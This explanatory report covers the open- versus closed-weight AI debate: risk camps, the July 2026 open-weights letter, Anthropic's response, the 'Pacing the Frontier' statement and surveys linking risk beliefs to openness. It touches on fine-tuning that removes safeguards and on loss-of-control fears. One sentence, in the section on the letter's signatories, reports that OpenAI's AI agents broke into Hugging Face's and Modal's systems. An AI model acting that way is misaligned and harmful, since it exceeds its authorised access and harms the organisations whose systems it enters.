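# Open and closed AI models: why views on openness cut across views on AI risk

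## What do "open" and "closed" mean, and which camps disagree about AI risk?

The debate over open and closed AI models is about whether developers of the most capable AI systems should publish them for anyone to download or keep them on their own servers and sell access. It goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 after some hesitation, and it now involves governments, chip makers, AI companies and much of the AI safety research field. Each side includes many people who see AI as highly dangerous and many who see less danger.

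Most of the argument is about the frontier, the most capable models at a given time. These models are currently closed. In October, *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, noted that the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed and that open ones trailed by a few months. Estimates of this lag depend on the measure. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimated in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that it was less than a year on prominent benchmarks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for hacking ability, a figure Hedlin cites in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

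Open models are common below the frontier. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) tracks 96 models and counts 51% of them as open in some way. It also found companies switching between open and closed from one version to the next. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, kept GPT-3 closed and published weights again with gpt-oss in 2025, while Meta went from the open-weight Llama to the closed Muse Spark. Few large developers have stuck to one approach, so "open" and "closed" are best used to describe a particular release.

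### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. The finished model uses its weights to calculate an output from each input. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, so whoever holds them has the expensive part. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service.

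Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that once a model's weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending data to the developer. This matters to a hospital or a bank. Smaller models run on a laptop, but hardware is a real obstacle for the largest ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Even at half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

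Anyone can also alter an open model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a new and much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a minority language or the conventions of medical notes. It can also remove safeguards, the training and filters developers use to try to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. This sometimes happens by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safeguards. Closed models have a milder version of this problem because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the developer sets the terms.

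The developer also can't see what people do with a model once they download it. Anthropic, by contrast, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some users run open models through commercial hosting companies, a fact often left out of the argument. Those hosts know which models they serve, and developers could arrange some monitoring with them.

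Developers also cannot undo the release of an open model, though they can open a closed one at any time. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters many casual wrongdoers, but copies on other people's disks can keep spreading. Developers who find a flaw cannot make anyone install the corrected version. Licence terms offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

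Outsiders can still copy or imitate a closed model. They may steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Rivals can also use distillation, in which they send the model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers, without needing access to the original weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others defended distillation as a widely used technique in the July 2026 open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to stop distillation at industrial scale and says it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.

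### The steps between fully closed and fully open

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. As Paris, Moon and Guo explain in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), the definition requires developers to release the code, the weights and information about the training data, and to let anyone use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Critics complain that it doesn't require developers to release the training data itself. Most open-weight models don't meet even this definition. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls them "open distribution" because users can run them but can't see how the developer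 built them or what data they learned from.

In practice developers choose among several steps:

1. Internal use only. Nobody outside the company can use the model at all. The example that Bengio and colleagues give is an older one, Google's Flamingo.
2. A chat or programming service. People type into an app, or send requests from their own software, and never touch the weights. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, works this way.
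3. Access for vetted users. The developer still runs the model but lets approved organisations use abilities that it withholds from the public. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a current case, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
4. Downloadable weights. Kimi K3 is among the most powerful. Most of the other capable models at this step are Chinese too, including GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8.
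5. Weights with data and code. The research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 together with its full training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) Ai2 describes outside researchers using that data to show that reworded copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Weights alone would not have let them do it.

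A developer decides both who gets access and what they get access to, so the steps do not form a single scale. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) builds its account around this distinction. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both choices, because everyone gets everything in the file.

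### Three feared outcomes

Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as a cyberattack or the release of an engineered virus. It is the concern most directly relevant to publishing a model's weights, because a developer's main defences are safeguards and monitoring, and publication weakens the safeguards and removes most of the monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because a release in one country reaches all the others.

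Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that people cannot stop. People disagree about how much publishing a model affects this risk. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks from open release, saying they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that judgement, publishes GLM 5.3 and so has a stake in the answer. Amodei, by contrast, counts serious alignment problems (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) among the dangers that may be greater when nobody can monitor or withdraw a model. Some of the risk has little to do with publication, because developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work, and if control failed there, it would happen inside a closed company before any release.

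Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or states gain lasting dominance by controlling AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that preventing it is the clearest argument for open models. Landay worries that a handful of firms will decide who gets access, what they pay and whose values are built in. Amodei worries that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful models and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights.

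### Four camps on risk

Pause advocates want frontier development halted or slowed until someone can show how to make it safe. Their main fear is usually losing control of AI. Their best-known early document is a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Safety proponents inside the closed labs share much of that worry but build frontier models anyway. They generally argue that others will build them regardless, and that it is better to have cautious developers among the leaders. Amodei is the most prominent of these proponents, but not the only one. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, as Willison (2026) reported.

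A third camp sees AI as an important but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, that will spread over decades and remain under human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They take misuse and inequality seriously but think talk of superintelligence is a poor basis for policy.

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and oppose most restraint, because they expect enormous benefits and consider delay a harm in itself. The investor Marc Andreessen is the best-known accelerationist. Some accelerationists think catastrophe is very unlikely, while others think it is possible but that slowing down would not make it less likely.

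None of these descriptions mentions weights. Some people in AI safety recognize that the two subjects are separate. For example, an online quiz called *AI Safety Compass* scores people on one axis for concern about AI risk and on another for whether they favor open or closed access, which gives four possible positions.

| | Supports open frontier models | Opposes open frontier models |
|---|---|---|
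| **High risk belief** | Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks |
| **Low risk belief** | Marc Andreessen, investor | Vinod Khosla, investor and early backer of OpenAI |

People hold all four combinations of views on openness and AI risk. In 2023, while his company was publishing the weights of its image models, Mostaque signed the pause letter and later a statement that put extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who also fears human extinction, has likened publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI will not come alive and kill us, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. Khosla worries far less about a murderous machine than about China winning the AI race, and in 2024 he attacked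 open release by asking whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project.

These four people are examples of the positions, and don't indicate how many people hold each one. The grid also simplifies their views. Khosla sees a low risk of catastrophe from loss of control, but a considerably greater one from a hostile state having the best models. Amodei fits neither column. He regards open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and rejects a ban, but wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

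### Who may use a model and who may build one

People arguing about openness often conflate two questions that have different answers. One is whether developers should publish model weights. The other is how many organisations should be able to build frontier models.

Publishing a finished model lets other people use and adapt it, but doesn't give them the chips, data or money to train the next one. Paris and colleagues use this point to argue against the comparison with open-source software, which anyone with the code and a computer can usually rebuild. If a single company published the world's best model every year, everyone could download it but would still depend on that company's decision to publish the next one. Landay similarly argues that if "open" only means downloadable, the world has exchanged one set of closed labs for another. Conversely, a dozen frontier developers could compete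 without any of them publishing their models' weights.

Export controls on chips, limits on distillation and public spending on computing power change who can build models, while release rules and safety tests mostly change what gets published. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that Chinese developers can't build models as strong as the American ones, but he opposes a ban on their open weights. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a document backed by companies, asks Washington both to hold off restrictions on open models and to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers.

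The two do affect each other. Published weights make it cheaper for a new developer to start, and distillation helps developers catch up with the leader, so a world with more open models probably has somewhat more organisations near the frontier. But the connection is loose, and a pause advocate who wants nobody to train a more capable model for now can be content for existing, weaker ones to stay available for download.

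## What happened when the AI industry had to take sides in July 2026?

In the second half of July 2026, a possible American ban on Chinese open-weight models pushed most large AI companies to take a public position on openness. Days later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement warning that AI could advance faster than people can control it. Many of them worked for companies that had just signed a letter in favour of open weights.

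### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

The US government had recently forced a model off the market. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using it or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to believe that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Fable came back on 1 July, after officials relaxed the controls.

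Two weeks later, on 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Moonshot described it as competitive with Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale, and charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with Anthropic's $50. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Within three days Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers, as Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

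At that point Moonshot had only promised to release K3's weights on 27 July. It published them that day, under a licence that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). So for most of the dispute, nobody outside Moonshot could download the model that had started it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in the meantime the American and British governments' AI testing bodies examined K3's hacking ability and found it significantly below that of other frontier models.

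On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cited people close to the government who said K3 had revived efforts to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Officials had considered several such measures in 2025, including a trade blacklist, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all of them.

These proposals targeted Chinese models, and nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights in general, as an expert pointed out in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. But most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so banning them would have removed much of the choice for American users of open models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta also feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House and lock in their lead. They worked out a counter-argument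 in private messages and calls, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder summarised in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

### The open-weights letter

The result, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on Friday 24 July. Nvidia and 24 other organisations signed the first version, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X.

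The signatories argue that open models give startups, universities and public bodies affordable access to advanced AI, and that customers who hold the weights do not depend on a single supplier. They also say open weights increase competition among model developers and in chips, cloud services and applications. On security, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would never detect in a closed one.

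Their requests are fairly modest. They want policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask officials not to treat ordinary distillation as theft, while accepting that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern. They do not ask any company to publish its best model. When Huang shared the letter, he wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

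The signatories concede the central point against them, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong remedy. The only specific misuse they discuss is cyberattack, so they don't directly answer readers who worry mainly about engineered viruses or loss of control over AI. The word "premature" also allows an organisation to sign and still support restrictions later if it thinks the evidence has become strong enough.

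That breadth helps to explain why the list grew so quickly. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had not signed on Friday but joined over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days after publication, and there were 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). A later version of the letter from Nvidia and its co-signatories has 273 names, including Amazon's.

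OpenAI could sign the letter without reversing its position, because the text asked only for no premature restrictions. Two days before the letter came out, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios for the same article that advances in Chinese open models showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, and were not an argument against openness. The next day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that having more models was a good thing, as *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported. Signing was also consistent with OpenAI's own practice, since it already publishes some smaller open-weight models.

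The full list includes organisations that rarely campaign together. Goodfire, which works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes), signed beside Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose co-founder dismisses the idea of AI killing us. EleutherAI, a research group that has built and published open models since 2020, signed beside Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal also signed, although OpenAI's AI agents had just broken into both companies' systems. Interpretability researchers outside the big companies have an obvious reason to sign, because they need a model's weights to study its internals. They need the weights whether or not they think AI is safe, and many people enter the field because they think it isn't.

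The campaign seems to have worked for a while. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times, reported that after the outcry the administration backed away from sanctions and bans and turned to making American models more competitive. But limits on the use of Chinese models were still under negotiation in early August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Anthropic's reply

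By Monday 27 July Anthropic was the only leading American developer that had not signed. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the company would not stop until it had kneecapped open source, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Amodei answered that day in a post for Anthropic.

He began with a denial that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to launch cyberattacks or biological attacks are not legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would shield companies like his own from competition, and said that this had never been his goal. In place of a ban he asked for three measures:

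1. Chip controls. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei considers this the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from building the strongest models.
2. Action against industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic already closes accounts that harvest its models' outputs, but it often spots them only after they have collected a great deal, and the operators use large numbers of fake accounts. PPC Land took these details from the post's footnotes. Amodei concludes that no company can solve the problem alone and that governments need to deter it.
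3. Mandatory safety testing. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means that China would have to take part.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and he endorsed its call for targeted legal remedies against abusive distillation. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wanted tests to settle the question.

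Both sides opposed a ban, so their remaining disagreement was over whether a developer should have to pass a safety test before publishing a very capable model. The signatories favoured protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suggests waiting for evidence of harm, while Amodei wants the evidence before release. His rule would apply equally to open and closed models, but it could be harder for open models to meet, because a developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters, monitoring or vetted access if a model does badly in the tests. Equal testing could therefore keep the most capable models closed without a ban on open weights. Amodei doesn't assume this outcome, and he points to new training methods that might make open models safer.

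Some critics didn't believe Amodei's denial. One unnamed source had told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Axios didn't identify the labs, so the source's claim neither confirms nor refutes what Amodei wrote about Anthropic. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That account is easier to reconcile with his post, because chip controls and action against distillation are restrictions of that kind.

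The Next Web found a different inconsistency. When the government acted against Fable in June, Anthropic complained that other public models could already do what officials were worried about. Supporters of open weights make a similar argument against a ban on Chinese models, saying it would take a capability away from law-abiding users while others kept it. But The Next Web acknowledged a difference that matters a lot to Amodei, which is that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it could monitor and withdraw, not to hand out copies. In the same statement, the company also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that it used a transparent process set out in law.

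### Pacing the Frontier

On Tuesday 28 July the debate shifted from whether to release models to how fast to build them. *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement by employees of AI companies, had 1,134 signatures by the end of that day and 1,324 by 2 August. It asks the US government to support international work on technical tools and governance that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

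The signatories worry about AI systems taking over AI research. If models can do most of the designing and training of their successors, progress might speed up until people can no longer understand or control the results. The signatories want society to be able to slow AI development if that happens. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

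The signatories also admit that they can't predict how much automation will speed up research, that the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist yet, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Critics focused on the last point. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs held back, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky remarked that the signatories could simply stop, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sinofsky's objection works only if one company stopping would make others more likely to stop, and the signatories expect its rivals to carry on.

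The drafters worded the statement so that people with different levels of alarm could accept it. Zvi Mowshowitz praised this choice in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, noting that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected, for instance, to the opening, which refers to a possible catastrophe by saying that a good outcome "is not guaranteed".

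akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) preserves the list of names and the public comments that seventy people left on the first day. The comments vary widely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it suicidal to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. A signature therefore shows that someone takes runaway progress seriously enough to prepare for it, but not that they expect a disaster.

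### The same companies on both lists

The statement does not mention open or closed weights, and the open-weights letter does not mention slowing AI down, but several companies are connected to both. The employee figures in this table come from the first-day list.

| Company | Signed the open-weights letter | Endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as a company | Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* |
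|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, after the first day | Yes | 330, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki |
| Google | Yes, after the first day | None reported | 191, including Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Yes, on the first day | None reported | 62, including chief scientist Shengjia Zhao |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | 533, including chief executive Dario Amodei |

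OpenAI, Google and Meta account for 583 of the 1,134 first-day signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, just over half. Smaller groups signed from organisations that backed open weights, including Microsoft, Amazon, EleutherAI, the French developer Mistral and the startup humans&. The first name listed is John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines did not sign the open-weights letter, but it was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

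The two letters conflict less than The Next Web suggested when it described them as opposite instincts, because a rule about publishing models is different from a rule about how fast to build new ones. When OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, it said it hoped to develop the necessary tools with other labs and "the open-source community". Some employees who want a way to slow down also fear, as many supporters of open models do, that a few people will end up controlling AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would have this result, and signed because he wanted time to design better ones. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems into private use by a select few.

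The two could still conflict in practice. An agreement to pace the frontier would have to cover the developers just behind it, and open weights and distillation help those developers catch up. Neither group of signatories explains how to deal with that.

A company's signature on the open-weights letter means that its leadership found the text acceptable, possibly for commercial reasons, but is little evidence of what its staff think. The overlap between the lists therefore can't show that hundreds of people both fear runaway AI and favour open weights. For example, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and his employer signed the open-weights letter, but Scientific American reported that Ball wrote in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

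Personal signatures are also imperfect evidence of what the signatories believe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so employees there could sign without contradicting their employer. Zhao's signature is probably better evidence of personal conviction, because on the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was criticising rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Of the first-day signatories, 267 withheld their names, perhaps because some saw a risk in signing publicly.

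Most employees didn't sign the statement. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The others may have disagreed, been cautious or never seen it. Because the organisers addressed the statement to people at frontier AI companies, we can't infer anything about the views of staff at Palantir or Andreessen Horowitz from their absence.

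The episode shows that a company can back open weights while its senior scientists ask for a way to slow AI down, and that OpenAI's leadership saw no contradiction in supporting both requests. Finding out how often one person holds both views would require asking the same people about both.

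## How weak is the link between risk beliefs and views on openness?

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how closely people's risk beliefs match their views on openness. Most surveys ask about only one of the two. Open letters, consultation responses and campaigns over legislation give further clues, but the people who take part are a poor sample of everyone with an opinion.

### What a weak correlation looks like

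Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they are worried about an AI catastrophe and whether they favour publishing the weights of the most capable models. These numbers are invented:

| | Favour open models | Oppose open models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Unworried** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The usual measure of how two yes-or-no answers go together is the phi coefficient, a correlation that runs from -1 to 1. At 0, knowing one answer tells you nothing about the other. At -1, every worried person opposes open models and every unworried person favours them. To calculate it, multiply the two numbers on one diagonal, subtract the product of the numbers on the other diagonal, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

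(20 × 20 - 30 × 30) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = -500 / 2,500 = -0.2

Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so one view accounts for 4% of the variation in the other. The variation is the share of people in favour multiplied by the share against. For the whole group that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Among both the worried and the unworried it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Sorting people by worry therefore removes 0.01 of the original 0.25, which is 4%.

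That figure makes the link sound more trivial than it is. You would guess about 50 of the 100 people's stances on openness correctly without knowing their risk beliefs, and 60 if you knew them. A 20-point gap would also matter a lot in a referendum. But you would still be wrong about 40 people. For comparison, if 5 of the worried and 45 of the unworried favoured open models, the correlation would be -0.8, and you could guess 90 correctly.

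Small surveys can easily miss a correlation of -0.2. With 51 respondents, chance could put the measured correlation anywhere from about -0.45 to 0.08. With 1,000, the range narrows to between -0.26 and -0.14.

### Surveys of experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports one of the few expert surveys to ask about open release. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. They rated 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Most respondents agreed with the practice "no unsafe open-sourcing", but seven (13.7%) disagreed. The average disagreement across all practices was 4.6%, and the highest was 16.2%, for avoiding sudden jumps in capability.

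So at least a few specialists in AI safety and governance object even to a qualified limit on open release. But Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so the seven who objected could have been the least worried or the most. The researchers chose respondents for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so the sample probably contained few people who dismiss the danger, which makes it hard to detect a difference between worried and unworried people. The wording is also a problem, because someone who considers most open releases safe can still oppose unsafe ones.

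Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring a link. In September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, they surveyed 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three of seven parts of a research project. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged but not required to share trained models, so the other 78% did not necessarily want closed models.

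Zhang and colleagues also asked about pre-publication review, in which an institution seriously discusses the ethical implications of research before publishing it. Fifty-nine percent of respondents supported it, and those who wanted to give AI safety a higher priority were significantly more likely to do so. This is the closest thing to a measured link between concern about AI and caution about publishing. However, the survey defined AI safety broadly, including making systems more robust, so respondents could give it priority without expecting a catastrophe. They could also support review without opposing publication, since an institution can review a model and then publish it.

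Beliefs about AI risk tend to go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. (P(doom) is slang for an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated and that people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Those who saw AI as a tool also wanted AGI sooner.

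None of Field's nine statements about AI concerned openness, so the survey can't show whether views on open models belong to either cluster. Only 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme.

The most promising data come from a University College London survey that asked about both AI risk and openness. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses the answers 4,260 AI researchers gave in June and July 2024. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and most agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". When asked for their single greatest worry, 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 3.9% the concentration of power.

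O'Donovan and colleagues did not report whether the most worried researchers were less likely to favour open source. But their earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that "optimist" and "pessimist" researchers had different views on AI, so the data could show whether they also differ on openness. The survey did not define "open source", so respondents may have interpreted the term differently.

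One comparison the team did publish gives a reason not to assume that worried people want restraint. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their biggest worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These figures describe groups, so the few who had that worry may not be the ones who wanted speed. But the figures show that the same belief can be associated with both more worry about these risks and more support for fast development.

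### Polls of the public

In September 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a cautious approach to AI. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. In the same poll, 71% said the potential risks of AI were greater than its potential benefits.

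The totals don't show whether the worried voters were the ones who opposed open models. At least 24% of voters (71 minus 47) considered the risks greater but didn't oppose open release. They may all have been undecided about open models, in which case all the opponents could have been worried and all the supporters unworried. But the totals would also allow all the supporters to have been worried. The institute avoided the word "weights" because it thought few respondents would know it, and many had probably never considered the question before.

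A June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans for the same institute seems to have had a similar result. TIME reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI but gave no figure.

More recent polls have focused on AI's dangers and included little about openness. In June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 84% agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The published findings cover off switches, safety tests and data centres, but not open models.

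That poll does show how much the answers depend on the alternatives. When the other option was data centres with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban local data centres, but only 38% did when the other option was data centres with guardrails. This 19-point drop is almost as large as the gap between worried and unworried people in the invented example. Support for open models might also differ greatly depending on whether the alternative was control by a few companies or mandatory safety testing.

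*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a clearer pattern from an experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Risk beliefs therefore predict some policy views, but the rules in this experiment did not differ in how they treated open models.

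Surveys about the number of AI developers have a similar gap. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal reported that 46% of foreign policy experts expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens. These predictions about 2035 may not match what the experts want.

No 2025 or 2026 survey of experts or the public appears to report how respondents' answers on risk relate to their answers on openness.

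### The statements of 2023

Public statements list their signatories, so in principle anyone can check who signed a warning about AI and who signed a defence of openness. The two main warnings were the pause letter of March 2023 and the statement on extinction of May 2023. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the main defence of openness that October, just before an international AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories of this defence accepted that people can abuse open models, but rejected the idea that tight corporate control is the only way to protect society.

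Some of the Mozilla signatories fit the expected pattern. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the Mozilla statement, and Field cites him as someone who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. The security researcher Bruce Schneier signed both the Mozilla statement and the one about extinction. But Schneier then wrote that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction, and that he had signed the extinction statement because he thought the risk was serious in the way that pandemics and nuclear war are. So even someone who signed both may not fear extinction and favour open models.

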